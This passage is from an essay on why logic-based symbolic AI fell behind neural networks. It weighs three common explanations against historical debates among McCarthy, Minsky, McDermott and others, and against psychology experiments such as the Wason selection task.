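# Why Logic-Based AI Fell Behind Neural Networks: Three Common Explanations

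## Logic-based AI and the three explanations of its decline

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that represents knowledge as symbols a person can read, such as names, formulas and if-then rules, and manipulates those symbols by explicit rules. It dominated the field from the mid-1950s until the 1990s. Logic-based AI is the part of symbolic AI that represents knowledge as formulas of a formal logic and draws conclusions by logical inference. A neural network is a program made of simple, connected numerical units. Training sets the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. Neural networks have overtaken logic-based programs on most tasks, and researchers disagree about why.

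Three explanations for the decline of logic-based AI recur. One is that researchers mistook logical inference for human reasoning. Another is that two-valued truth, the rule that every statement is either true or false, is too rigid for everyday knowledge. The third is that the systems did not learn. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (Vityaev and Mantsivoda, 2025) states all three in about a page and ranks them. Whether they are right depends partly on what the systems did and partly on which researchers are meant, because people within symbolic AI disagreed about logic from early on.

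### One logical inference and one neural network

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, designed an early program of the logic-based kind, at least on paper. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, called it the advice taker. A user would give it statements about a situation and a goal, and it would deduce what to do. In his example a man sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. Two of the facts are:

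at(I, desk)
at(desk, home)

Here "at" is a predicate, a symbol for a property or relation, and at(x, y) means that x is at y. A general rule makes the relation transitive:

at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)

The letters x, y and z are variables. To apply the rule, the program puts "I" for x, "desk" for y and "home" for z, which gives a special case:

at(I, desk), at(desk, home) → at(I, home)

Both statements to the left of the arrow are already on the list of facts. The program can therefore add the statement on the right, at(I, home), by modus ponens, the rule that allows inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". McCarthy intended to combine the substitution and the modus ponens into one operation so that the machine would not fill up with special cases of general statements.

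Premises imply a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Implication doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. When McCarthy presented the paper at a conference in 1958, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that "at" seemed to include being in the immediate neighborhood of something, which would make the rule false. Applying it enough times would put everything next to everything else.

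The full airport plan uses 16 premises, including rules about where one can walk and where one can drive, and eight deduced statements, the last of which is an instruction to walk to the car. McCarthy gave only a tentative sketch of how the program would pick those premises from everything in its memory and then find the right deductions.

A neural network reaches its answer by arithmetic. To label a photograph, for example, it starts with a list of numbers giving the brightness of each point. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. In a common design, it passes on the total if that is positive, or zero otherwise. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −3, the total is 1.8 − 0.6, so the unit passes on 1.2. If the two weights were swapped, the total would be −2.3, so it would pass on zero. Each later layer does the same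 with the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer has one unit for each possible label, and the label with the highest total is the answer. A programmer chooses the number of units and how they connect, but the weights come from training on examples, usually by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Such a network has no line that corresponds to at(desk, home). What it has learned from its examples is spread across its weights, and a large network has billions of them. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) quotes three pioneers of neural networks, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, on the difference. They say that in the logic-inspired approach people design both the symbolic expressions and the rules of inference by hand, while in the brain-inspired approach they design rules for changing connection strengths.

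### Logicists, simulators and the critics of logic

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who co-wrote an influential 1969 paper, were logicists, researchers who hold that logic is the right framework for representing knowledge and drawing conclusions in AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, the main motive for using logic was that writing a problem down in it helps the researcher understand the problem, even if the finished program does not run on theorem proving. The entry also cites the AI researcher Robert C. Moore's distinction between three uses of logic: as a tool of analysis, as a way of representing knowledge, and as a programming language. A logicist can give up logic as a programming language and keep the other two uses.

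McCarthy saw AI as a branch of computer science, not a theory of the human mind. In a draft of his *Review of John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1987), he complained that Haugeland, a philosopher, treated the field as a branch of biology. He compared it to linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints. He left the question of how far human intelligence is digital to psychologists and physiologists, and suggested that hormones might intervene in thought in an analog way. His earlier writing does not separate AI from the study of human thought quite as clearly. The summary of the 1960 paper describes its target as elementary verbal reasoning that any normal person can carry out and that no program had yet simulated.

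Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out to simulate people. The citation for their Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, credits them with detailed theories of human problem solving and with programs that used those theories to imitate human behavior. Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), defined a physical symbol system as one made up of symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions built out of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any such system, if large enough, can be organized to have general intelligence.

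Newell and Simon traced the idea to formal logic, particularly the work of Frege and of Whitehead and Russell, who had turned proof into a matter of manipulating tokens under fixed rules. But the hypothesis does not require the processes to be logical inferences. A program that rewrites expressions by a rule of thumb, with no guarantee of preserving truth, is also a symbol system. McCarthy himself distinguished the advice taker from the Logic Theory Machine, which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw to prove theorems. The Logic Theory Machine had logic as its subject matter, but its know-how for finding proofs was in the program code. In the advice taker, the know-how was to consist of logical statements too. Newell later went further in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), where he held that logic is for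 analyzing knowledge and is not what intelligent agents reason with.

Marvin Minsky, of MIT, rejected logic but still favored symbolic models. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed storing knowledge in frames, which are data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the particulars, filled with default values that are replaced when something fits the case better. The essay ends with an attack on the "logistic" approach. His arguments there are covered in the discussion of implication and reasoning, along with those of Drew McDermott, a logicist who later changed his mind. Minsky was equally critical of numerical representations. He wrote that "a Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it," and he thought symbolic models were deeper. By that standard, the totals that a neural network passes from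 layer to layer cannot support further reasoning.

The three explanations therefore do not apply equally to everyone. The objection that logical inference differs from human reasoning counts against Newell and Simon only where their simulations relied on logical inference, and against McCarthy only so far as he was modeling people. Minsky would have agreed with it. The objection that their systems failed to learn, if true, could count against all of them.

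The nickname for the whole enterprise has blurred these differences. Haugeland coined "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). He used it for the thesis that intelligence comes from thinking reasonably about what one knows, and that thinking reasonably amounts to manipulating symbols inside the head or the machine. Talking to Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he said that logic had inspired this thesis because it is a kind of symbol manipulation long associated with thinking, but that real human thinking is much more than logical inference. The hope was to generalize from logic to other kinds of symbol manipulation. He also left out commercial expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists to a narrow field, because they were not meant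 to explain the mind. McCarthy considered this omission one of the book's mistakes. Other writers have since used GOFAI for symbolic AI in general.

### What Vityaev and Mantsivoda say went wrong

Evgenii Vityaev of the Sobolev Institute of Mathematics in Novosibirsk and Andrei Mantsivoda of Irkutsk State University note that symbolic methods based on mathematical logic never came close to the results of neural networks, even though a handbook on automated reasoning runs to over two thousand pages. They attribute this to three "severe miscalculations".

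On the first, they write that treating logical inference as human reasoning is "erroneous and misleading". They see inference as a way to write down and verify results already obtained. Mathematicians look for a proof largely by intuition, and for this a large language model that writes out intermediate steps may be more reliable than a logical search, because intuition overcomes the combinatorial explosion, in which the possible steps multiply beyond what a machine can search. This argument combines a psychological claim, that people do not find their conclusions by logical inference, with an engineering claim, that inference is a poor way for a machine to find them. The engineering claim could be true even if nobody had confused inference with human thought, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

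They are less sure about two-valued logic. True and false are too inflexible for knowledge that comes in many grades of uncertainty, but this is "probably not the most crucial problem", since many logics with subtler ways of handling truth have been just as unsuccessful in AI. Their example, modal logic, is not a good one. Modal logics add operators for notions such as necessity and possibility, but in their standard form every statement is still either true or false in each possible situation. Logics with intermediate truth values would have been a better example.

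The third miscalculation is the lack of learning, which they call "decisive." They argue that classical models have no reliable tools for taking in feedback and adjusting to a changing world.

A few lines later, Vityaev and Mantsivoda rank the problems differently. They now call the "basic problem" of GOFAI a wrong focus on reasoning, when researchers should have modeled imagination, and they call lack of learning "the second problem". By imagination they mean the ability to hold in mind a consistent picture of a situation, which one can draw facts from and check conclusions against. One could try to reconcile the two rankings by treating the wrong focus as the root cause and the lack of learning as what settled the outcome, but Vityaev and Mantsivoda do not say this. The basic problem also differs from the first miscalculation, because modeling reasoning badly is a different mistake from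 choosing to model reasoning.

They also recommend their own symbolic method, which stores facts about a domain and learns probabilistic rules from them by counting. The probability of a rule is the number of cases in which its conditions and conclusion both hold, divided by the number in which its conditions hold. In an invented example about a group of people and their hair, the rule that anyone under 16 is a student has a probability of 0.98. The method learns, handles degrees of certainty, and is meant to model imagination, so it is designed to avoid each fault they find in the older systems. This doesn't suggest that their diagnosis is false, but it is a reason to want independent evidence, since they support the ranking with a short argument and no comparison of systems.

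Their use of Haugeland's term is also slightly inaccurate. They apply it to methods based on mathematical logic, but Haugeland meant symbol manipulation more broadly. They also treat it as a judgment on methods that neural networks had beaten, which had not happened by 1985. Haugeland recalled that the older approach had begun to lose its dominance by then and that many younger scientists were turning to networks.

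### Where logic-based AI fell behind

Logic-based AI lost ground to neural networks in many fields, but not all. Avigad, who has spent his career on logic and symbolic methods at Carnegie Mellon University, describes neural networks taking over image processing, language processing and models of human cognition, one after another. They also took over speech recognition. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue used symbolic methods to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the neural program AlphaZero later surpassed it. Eiter, also a logic researcher, gives a similar list in *Symbolic AI* (2024). He writes that early symbolic systems could not handle vision and other sensory input, deeper understanding of natural language, or search spaces that explode, and that symbolic AI still struggles with these.

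His list of successes is about as long. The clearest is verification, which means proving that a chip or a program meets its specification. He cites as a landmark the 1996 work of Edmund Clarke and colleagues on the division error in Intel's Pentium processor. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft now use such methods. Much of the progress came from SAT solvers, programs that take a formula made of true-or-false variables and look for values that make it true. For "A or B, and not both", a solver could return A true and B false. Real problems can have a great many variables, which solvers handle by exploiting structure in the formula. Eiter also lists scheduling and large configuration problems, such as fitting together the components of an industrial plant. He argues that learning from data is of limited value there because the constraints are strict, the problem changes from case to case,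 and data are often missing.

These successes cast some doubt on the explanations. A SAT solver uses only two truth values and solves formulas without being trained on examples. Rigid truth values and hand-written knowledge may have ruined logic-based AI at vision, but they did not stop it from checking chips. Anyone who blames the decline on a defect should therefore say which kinds of task it affects and why.

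### Three tests for an explanation

According to each explanation, logic-based AI fell behind because of a particular defect. It is easy to find a difference between logic-based AI and neural networks and call it the cause. Three questions help identify which differences mattered.

Critics often describe symbolic AI from memory, and the record on whether its systems could learn is more mixed than they suggest. When McCarthy wrote "Programs with Common Sense", Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already adjusting the weights it used to evaluate positions and avoiding moves that had lost before. McCarthy thought this kind of learning was too shallow because it could not discover an abstract principle of play. But his stated aim was to make programs "that learn from their experience as effectively as humans do", and he postponed work on learning because he thought a program must be able to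 be told something before it can learn it. He chose this order of work deliberately, though it may have been the wrong choice.

If symbolic systems did have the defect, the next question is whether symbolic systems that lacked it did better. If removing the defect brought little improvement, it was at most one of several obstacles. Vityaev and Mantsivoda use this test once, when they give less weight to two-valued logic as an explanation because richer logics fared no better. They do not apply it to the lack of learning, although symbolic programs that learned from examples existed and their results can be looked up.

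The remaining question is whether other systems without the defect succeeded at the same time. Neural networks could learn and worked with graded values long before they overtook logic-based AI. According to Avigad, participants at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI discussed them along with symbolic methods, and research on them continued for decades while the field increasingly favored symbolic methods. He places the decisive shift toward neural networks between 2011 and 2020. If learning had been enough, neural networks should have overtaken logic programs in the 1960s. An explanation that fails this test may still identify something neural networks needed to succeed, but it must also explain what else had changed by the 2010s.

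## Implication and reasoning

The explanation that researchers mistook logical inference for human reasoning depends on three claims:

1. Logic-based AI took logical inference to be what reasoning is.
2. Reasoning is something else.
3. A system built on a wrong account of reasoning will perform poorly.

The claim about what researchers believed is historical, and their papers and drafts are the best evidence for it. Whether reasoning differs from inference is partly a conceptual question, which philosophers have worked on, and partly a question about how people reach conclusions, which psychologists have studied in experiments. The claim about performance needs evidence from working systems.

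### Harman on belief and implication

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, objected to equating reasoning with proof. He described reasoning as a procedure for revising one's beliefs, either by adding new ones or by giving up old ones. Implication, by contrast, is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone believes them. Logicians call modus ponens a rule of inference, but it isn't about belief in particular. The nearest rule about belief would be that anyone who believes A, and believes that if A then B, may also believe B. Harman argued that this rule has several exceptions, whereas modus ponens has none.

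A person who notices that their beliefs imply something absurd should usually give up one of those beliefs. Bar-Hillel did this when he rejected McCarthy's rule for "at" because it led to an absurd conclusion. He could tell by logic alone that the rule, the facts about where things are, and the denial of the conclusion could not all be true, but he needed something else to decide which of them to drop.

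In other cases B is true but not worth believing. The man at the desk could infer that he is at the desk or on the moon, that he is at the desk or on Mars, and so on without end. Harman wrote that a finite mind should not fill itself with trivial consequences, because they would leave no room for anything else. He meant explicit beliefs, the ones a person stores. People also have many implicit beliefs, which take up no space. For example, almost everyone believes that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 without ever having thought about it.

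Harman also found exceptions to the weaker rule "Avoid inconsistency!", under which logic only limits what a person may believe. Someone who discovers a contradiction among their beliefs may not have the time or ability to find the faulty one. It can then be sensible to live with the contradiction and keep it from affecting the rest of their thinking, which Harman considered the right attitude for most people toward many paradoxes. He added that a rational person who knows they make mistakes should believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, which makes it impossible for all their beliefs to be true.

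In standard logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. If someone believed everything their beliefs implied, a single unnoticed contradiction among those beliefs would lead them to believe every statement.

A conclusion can also be much less probable than any one of the premises that imply it. Suppose that ten independent statements each have a probability of 0.9, so each is reasonable to believe. Together they imply that all ten are true, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Harman made this point with two statements. He did not conclude that people should replace beliefs with probabilities, because he thought the memory and computation required could grow exponentially.

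Harman did not conclude that logic has no special role in reasoning. He thought it quite defensible to regard logic as a science like physics, only more abstract, and was surprised to find nobody who held this view without qualification, but he could not quite accept it himself. One argument against it comes from a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises A and B but refuses the conclusion Z. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept "if A and B, then Z" as another premise, but it still refuses Z, however many premises he adds. The usual moral is that logic must contain rules as well as truths. Harman replied that the tortoise lacks a readiness to draw conclusions, which reasoners need for conclusions of every kind, logical or not. Likewise, McCarthy's list of facts about the airport yields no conclusion, however many formulas one adds, until some procedure works on it.

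Harman proposed that implication matters to reasoning because it matters to explanation. On his account, reasoners try to make their beliefs explain more while changing as few of them as possible. This would explain why they tolerate a contradiction when removing it would mean giving up too much. He described the theory as a failure that might still be instructive. His case that implication and reasoning differ is therefore much stronger than his account of how they are connected.

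Harman's exceptions all apply to machines too. A robot has limited memory, picks up false premises and runs into contradictions that it has no time to resolve. A logicist therefore can't answer Harman just by pointing out that AI is not a theory of the human mind. The logicist has to explain what, besides implication, determines which formulas the machine adds, keeps and deletes.

### Doyle on inference as an action

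Jon Doyle, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, applied the distinction to AI in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). He wrote that logicists had mistaken reasoning for part of an agent's structure when it is one of the agent's activities. It is natural to hope that inferences will be deductive if they fill in a structure that the agent's beliefs already determine, but rational if they are actions that change the agent's state of mind. An inference is rational in this sense if it is worth doing given what the agent wants.

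The value of an inference depends on goals as well as beliefs. Suppose two programs have McCarthy's facts about the desk, the home and the car, but one has to get the man to the airport and the other has to find his lost pen. The same statements follow from those facts for both programs, but a deduction about the car helps only the first unless the pen might be in the car. Doyle made the point more strongly, saying that two agents with identical beliefs could be intelligent or stupid, "competent or comatose," depending on their motivations.

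He also thought that deduction, even when well chosen, is a small part of reasoning, much smaller than changing one's assumptions. He interpreted a default, such as assuming that a car will start, as a preference for making that assumption. Adopting the assumption is then a choice, and it doesn't have to follow from any set of premises.

Doyle's reply contains evidence both for and against the charge. He attributed to logicists the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. But he also wrote that everyone in AI knows that most possible deductions are a waste of effort, and that designers of deduction systems work hard to avoid them. Those designers have already noticed that implication and reasoning differ, whatever their theory is. Doyle also kept a central part of the logicist method. He wanted researchers to write down an agent's knowledge,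 preferences and plans formally before building the agent.

### Minsky on facts and advice

Minsky had made several of these objections in 1974, when he attacked the "logistic" approach at the end of his essay on frames. He used "logistic" to describe systems that completely separate statements of fact from general rules of inference. He thought this separation was the main defect and that changing the formal language would not fix it. A thinker also needs to know when to use each fact and when not to.

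He gave the example of telling a program not to cross a road if a car is coming. If the program had to prove that no car was coming, it would rarely cross, because there is usually no such proof. A sensible pedestrian looks both ways and crosses if a brief search turns up no car. That rule is about how hard to look and what to do when the search finds nothing. The more facts the program has about speeds, blind driveways and reckless drivers, the less practical a proof becomes.

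Minsky thought the demand for consistency was valuable in mathematical logic but had done great harm to models of the mind. "Thinking always begins with suggestive but imperfect plans and images," he wrote, and people gradually replace these with better ones that are usually still imperfect. A system whose statements must all be true cannot easily represent a partly correct plan. He also objected that adding an axiom to such a system can never remove a conclusion, which is a problem for rules with exceptions.

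His frames store facts together with advice on how to use the frame, what to expect next, and what to do if the expectation fails. He conceded that the scheme was incomplete, and that he often proposed ways to represent knowledge without specifying the processes that would use them. In 1974 he was therefore comparing an alternative that nobody had fully built with logic programs that had run into trouble.

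An obvious logicist reply is to write the advice down as more formulas, as McCarthy had planned for the advice taker. Whether this could work became one of the main questions in the 1980s.

### McDermott's change of mind

Drew McDermott of Yale had been one of the leading advocates of logic in AI, but he gave up the position in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). His main target was Patrick Hayes's *Naive Physics Manifesto*, which proposed writing down everyday knowledge of the physical world in logic. *Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with replies. The Knowledge Engineering Review's *From the journals* lists 26 of them, including Hayes's "A critique of pure treason" and Geoffrey Hinton's "Models of human inference".

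McDermott first reconstructed the logicist argument. Programs need a lot of knowledge, as almost everyone in AI would accept, and they must represent it somehow. Researchers should write the knowledge down before they write the programs, because people who start with the program tend to give the knowledge too little attention. Logic is a suitable notation because it defines precisely what its formulas mean and what they imply.

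The argument also depends on the assumption that much of a future program's reasoning will be deductive. With no program to run, a researcher can test a set of formulas only by working out what they imply, which would not otherwise be a good test of what the program could do with them.

One of his examples was whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. *Searching Beyond Reason* (Bobrow and Stefik, 1987) describes the answer as drawing on geometry, topology and perhaps the properties of materials. It depends on whether the wire will bend, whether it will fit through the hole in the key, and whether the keys will then stay on. Logic was attractive because somebody could write a theory of each subject in the same language, combine the theories and deduce the answer.

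McDermott had come to think that this would rarely work. "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions," he wrote. Someone who sees an empty soda cup infers how it got there, but many causes could have left the same cup, so the evidence doesn't imply any one of them. Similarly, people act on plans they cannot prove will work, since something unforeseen could always interfere.

McDermott considered and rejected six defenses of the logicist position. Logicists could say, for instance, that deduction is an idealization of reasoning. They could also point to the success of logic programming, in which programs consist of logical formulas, or to the new non-monotonic logics, in which an added premise can remove a conclusion. What he called the "meta-theory" defense bears most directly on Harman's and Minsky's objections. It proposes a second set of formulas about how to use the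 first, specifying for example which deductions to try and which results to throw away.

He complained that there was nothing to say about the idea in general, and that "for any given case there is too much to say," because each case would need its own detailed model. He also objected that if the extra formulas could control the machine in any way whatever, then "we might as well admit that we are programming after all." This leaves logicists with a dilemma. Weak control formulas don't solve the problem of choosing inferences, while formulas strong enough to solve it put most of the intelligence in a control program that happens to use logical notation. Checking what the original facts imply then no longer reveals much about what the machine will do.

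McDermott took no pleasure in this. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, David Israel (1987) compared him to a disillusioned Communist who turns on the party, but thought he was too reasonable to fit that type.

### The critics who thought he had not gone far enough

Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik, of the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, accepted that controlling inference takes a great deal of detailed knowledge, but not that programming must therefore be unprincipled. Stefik's planning program Molgen, for example, used separate layers of control, each with its own search space. Bobrow and Stefik held that logic has one benefit, making soundness explicit. Deduction has no procedure for generating possible solutions and no way of ranking them. They wanted to return logic to its original purpose of letting people inspect the assumptions and steps in a finished piece of reasoning.

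They also rejected the plan of writing knowledge down first. In their experience with expert systems, much of the necessary knowledge was not in any textbook. An expert had to work with a "stupid" program and compare its behavior with their own before anyone could find out what was missing. Builders had to put each new piece of knowledge where the program would use it, because the system would not organize itself.

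Bobrow and Stefik noted that production rules, the if-then rules common in expert systems, had raised the same hope as logic and led to the same disappointment. If systems that were not designed as theorem provers also failed to absorb new knowledge easily, mistaking inference for reasoning is not the whole explanation. Writing the knowledge by hand may have caused the trouble in both kinds of system.

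Carl Hewitt of MIT, in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), objected that all six defenses concerned conclusions that deduction fails to reach. He thought the deeper problem was that knowledge from many sources contradicts itself. He imagined several small theories about the safety of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California on a given date, with one implying that the plant is safe and another that it isn't. Similar conflicts arise over what to do. A company has a reason to raise its price if it wants higher profits, and a reason not to if it also wants more customers.

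Hewitt valued deduction within a small, consistent theory. Anyone can check a proof in such a theory, at any time and place, from the proof's text alone. He proposed settling conflicts between theories through debate and negotiation. This resembles Harman's advice to isolate a contradiction, but Hewitt expected the contradictions to be permanent. He doubted that anybody could write one consistent set of axioms about a nuclear plant, let alone about the everyday world. As an alternative, he broadly described how organizations of people and computers could reach decisions, but his paper reports no program that does so.

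### McCarthy's draft replies

McCarthy's files from 1986 contain several drafts of a reply to McDermott. In the one that bears McCarthy's name, he acknowledged that McDermott had found real difficulties but was not discouraged, mainly because researchers had barely begun to explore non-monotonic reasoning (McCarthy, 1986, *Logic in AI*). He would pursue logic even if things were as gloomy as McDermott thought, "largely because that's what I know how to do." He considered logic one of the alternatives as long as no other approach solved the problems that gave logic trouble.

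Two more drafts, both dated October 14, 1986, are unsigned. McCarthy wrote his published reply with Vladimir Lifschitz, so either or both of them may have written *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), which uses "we" throughout. This draft contains the best answer to McDermott's remark that few interesting inferences are deductions. According to the draft, the question is which inferences can usefully be made by deduction, whether or not they were deductions originally. Someone who has never studied geometry can see, from images and intuition, that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. This is also a theorem, and AI systems that deal with shapes would be far worse off if nobody had made geometry deductive. Similarly, a programmer can look at a program in ALGOL, an early programming language, and see that it tests whether a number is prime, but this could be deduced only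 after somebody had formally defined the language's meaning.

The argument works against anyone who objects to deduction merely because people don't reason that way, but it is less effective against McDermott. By the draft's own account, each new area took many years of foundational work, often with major inventions, and common-sense physics can be expected to require the same. That makes the success of logic-based AI depend on inventions that did not yet exist. Even in geometry, where the deductions are available, somebody still has to decide which theorem is worth proving.

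The other unsigned draft, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), is probably McCarthy's own, since its author writes "I" and mentions Lifschitz by name. It illustrates the difficulty with an example. A person can find the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing the fall. The distance is half the acceleration of gravity times the square of the time, so a fall of three seconds means about 44 meters. That step is pure calculation, but the person first has to think of using the formula and realize that a watch can supply the time. The author assigned this part to common-sense reasoning, which he thought had to be non-monotonic in machines as it is in people.

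The notes concede that inferring a cause from an empty cup involves something other than deduction, but maintain that deduction is an essential part of it. They concede less about plans. They argue that, within a simplified model of a situation, one does something very like proving that a plan will work, and that deciding the model is close enough to the real situation takes other kinds of reasoning as well. They also reject the metatheory defense, but for a different reason from McDermott's: formulas about how to use a theory don't help if the theory itself is inadequate.

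But his tone was more combative than the signed draft's. He called logic "the only game in town" and wrote that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that was not just logic in disguise. He bet that anyone who tried to express general common-sense knowledge in a new formalism would end up reintroducing most of logic. Neural networks eventually beat logic on most tasks, but his bet did not cover them, because they acquire such knowledge without anyone writing it down.

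### Which researchers the charge fits

The claim that logic-based AI took logical inference to be reasoning has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, researchers believed that people reason by logical inference, but it is hard to find a leading logicist who believed this. Newell and Simon did want to explain human thought, but their hypothesis concerned symbol manipulation in general, and Newell denied that intelligent agents reason with logic. Minsky was one of the people who most openly treated AI and psychology as a single subject, but he was also one of logic's harshest critics. He wrote in 1974 that he saw no purpose in separating the study of human thought from the design of intelligent machines, because neither field had good enough theories yet.

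The logicists' stated claims are about machines. In a draft of *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, the Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson (1987) listed three theses that the logical approach usually involves: intelligent machines will have knowledge of their surroundings; the most versatile ones will store much of that knowledge as sentences; and the language of those sentences must be at least as expressive as first-order logic. First-order logic can state that one of two things is true without specifying which, or that everything of a certain kind has some property. Nilsson thought some critics of logic were confused about what its users claimed.

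Nilsson explained the purpose of deduction with a robot that paints boxes green. The robot acts only when its memory contains a sentence of the form "this object is a box". Suppose it has stored the sentences that all blue things are boxes and that object G17 is blue. These imply that G17 is a box, but the robot does nothing, because it responds to the form of its stored sentences and "G17 is a box" is not among them. Once a deduction adds that sentence, the robot starts painting. The new sentence adds no information about the world, but it puts old information into a form that the robot can use. This is a good reason to build deduction into a machine, whether or not people think that way. Nilsson's machine could also modify and delete sentences and use other kinds of inference, so he had not confused implication with the whole activity of changing beliefs.

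McCarthy's wording changed over a few weeks in January 1988, while he was drafting a paper for the Journal of Philosophical Logic. In a version from early in the month, *The Logic Approach to AI* (McCarthy, 1988), he wrote that the "most straightforward approach" to AI was to express what a system needs to know in logic and have it deduce what to do. By the end of the month, he had retitled the paper *Logical Problems Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1988) and called the approach "one way of making intelligent computer programs." Both versions describe how to build a machine, and they differ only in how strongly they recommend the method.

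The weak version of the charge is that researchers believed deduction could do most of the reasoning an intelligent machine needs. This fits Hayes's manifesto, as McDermott read it, and McDermott's own earlier work. It partly fits McCarthy. His advice taker was to decide what to do by deducing it, and nearly thirty years later he still described the approach in those terms. But by then he knew that ordinary deduction lacked something, and he was relying on an extension of logic, non-monotonic reasoning, to supply it.

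Vityaev and Mantsivoda's phrase "human reasoning" thus puts the charge in the form that applies to the fewest people. Harman's examples still count against the weak version, because a machine that relies on implication needs another way to choose its conclusions and drop its mistakes. The logicists of the 1980s were working on this, so they can hardly have overlooked the difference between implication and reasoning, but they may have misjudged how much of the work lay outside implication.

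## How people reason in experiments

Harman used examples to argue that implication and reasoning are different things. Since the 1920s, psychologists have run experiments on a separate question, which is how often people draw the conclusions that their premises imply. Some AI researchers consider the results clear. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) reported a consensus that people's reasoning is "nothing like" mathematical logic, which aims at validity. An argument is valid if its premises imply its conclusion.

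The claim could mean that people often get logic problems wrong, or that they reach their answers, right or wrong, without applying logical rules. Evidence for one is not always evidence for the other. For example, a theorem prover that runs out of time fails to give the right answer, even though it only applies logical rules.

### Wason's cards

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, introduced the best-known test in 1966. In one version, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, then asks which cards the participant would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

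The answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 on its back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on its back. The 3 cannot break it, because the rule allows other letters on the back of a 3.

Few people choose these two cards. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, pooled four earlier experiments on 128 students. Five chose D and 7. Another 59 chose D and 3, and 42 chose D alone. According to Language Log's *The Wason selection test*, fewer than a quarter of people consistently gave the right answer in the many later replications with letters, numbers or colors.

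Wason and Shapiro tested whether practice would help. They had 12 students turn over 24 cards one at a time and say whether each card made a rule of this kind true, made it false or was irrelevant. The students judged nearly all the cards correctly, but only two of the 12 then chose correctly which of four cards to turn over. Another 12 students practiced by naming a letter or number that would make the rule true or false. Five of them chose correctly, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. A student could therefore know which combinations would break the rule and still not look for them. Minsky similarly complained that logic programs stored facts without any guidance on when to use them.

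Everyday material sometimes helps a great deal. In another experiment, Wason and Shapiro gave 16 students the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car" and cards showing Manchester, Leeds, Car and Train. Ten correctly chose Manchester and Train, compared with two of 16 students given letters and numbers. The psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox could not reproduce this effect with American students, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. In 1982, however, they found a large effect with a rule about the drinking age. About three quarters of their students solved that version, according to Nautilus. If the legal age is 21, for example, the solution is to check the beer drinker's age and the 19-year-old's drink.

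If people applied general rules of inference to the form of a sentence, the problems about letters and drinkers should be equally easy. Psychology in Action describes the alternative that people use a small set of rules for permissions. One rule is that anybody who does the restricted thing must meet the condition, and another is that anybody who doesn't meet the condition must not do it. Someone following both rules would check the beer drinker and the 19-year-old. These are if-then rules, like those in an expert system, but they apply only to permissions.

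The drinking version also gives students a different task. A student looking for underage drinkers takes the law for granted and checks whether people obey it, whereas a student with the cards has to find out whether the rule is true. This makes it harder to credit the whole improvement to familiar content. But *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that what people know about a subject affects how they reason with if-then statements even in mathematics.

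Wason and Shapiro suggested one reason why people choose the 3. Students may have treated the four cards as a sample from a larger pack and looked for evidence that would make the rule more probable. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater later developed this idea into a theory that people choose the cards they can expect to be most informative.

Suppose that in a large pack one card in ten has a D and one in five has a 3. If letters and numbers are unrelated, a 3 has a D on its back one time in ten. If the rule is true, every D is paired with a 3, so half of the 3s have a D. Turning over a 3 therefore helps to tell these possibilities apart. A 7 has a D on its back one time in ten if letters and numbers are unrelated, and never if the rule is true. Finding a D there would show that the rule is false, but a 7 usually has some other letter, which is weak evidence. If the two possibilities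 start out equally likely, turning over a 3 removes nearly three times as much uncertainty on average as turning over a 7.

So choosing D and 3 is reasonable when testing a rule about a large pack in which Ds and 3s are uncommon. Wason and Shapiro had told their students that the rule applied only to the four cards, so on this theory most of the students answered a different question from the one they were asked. They made a logical error, but perhaps by using a method that works well in ordinary life, where rules usually cover far more cases than anyone can inspect.

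### Believable conclusions

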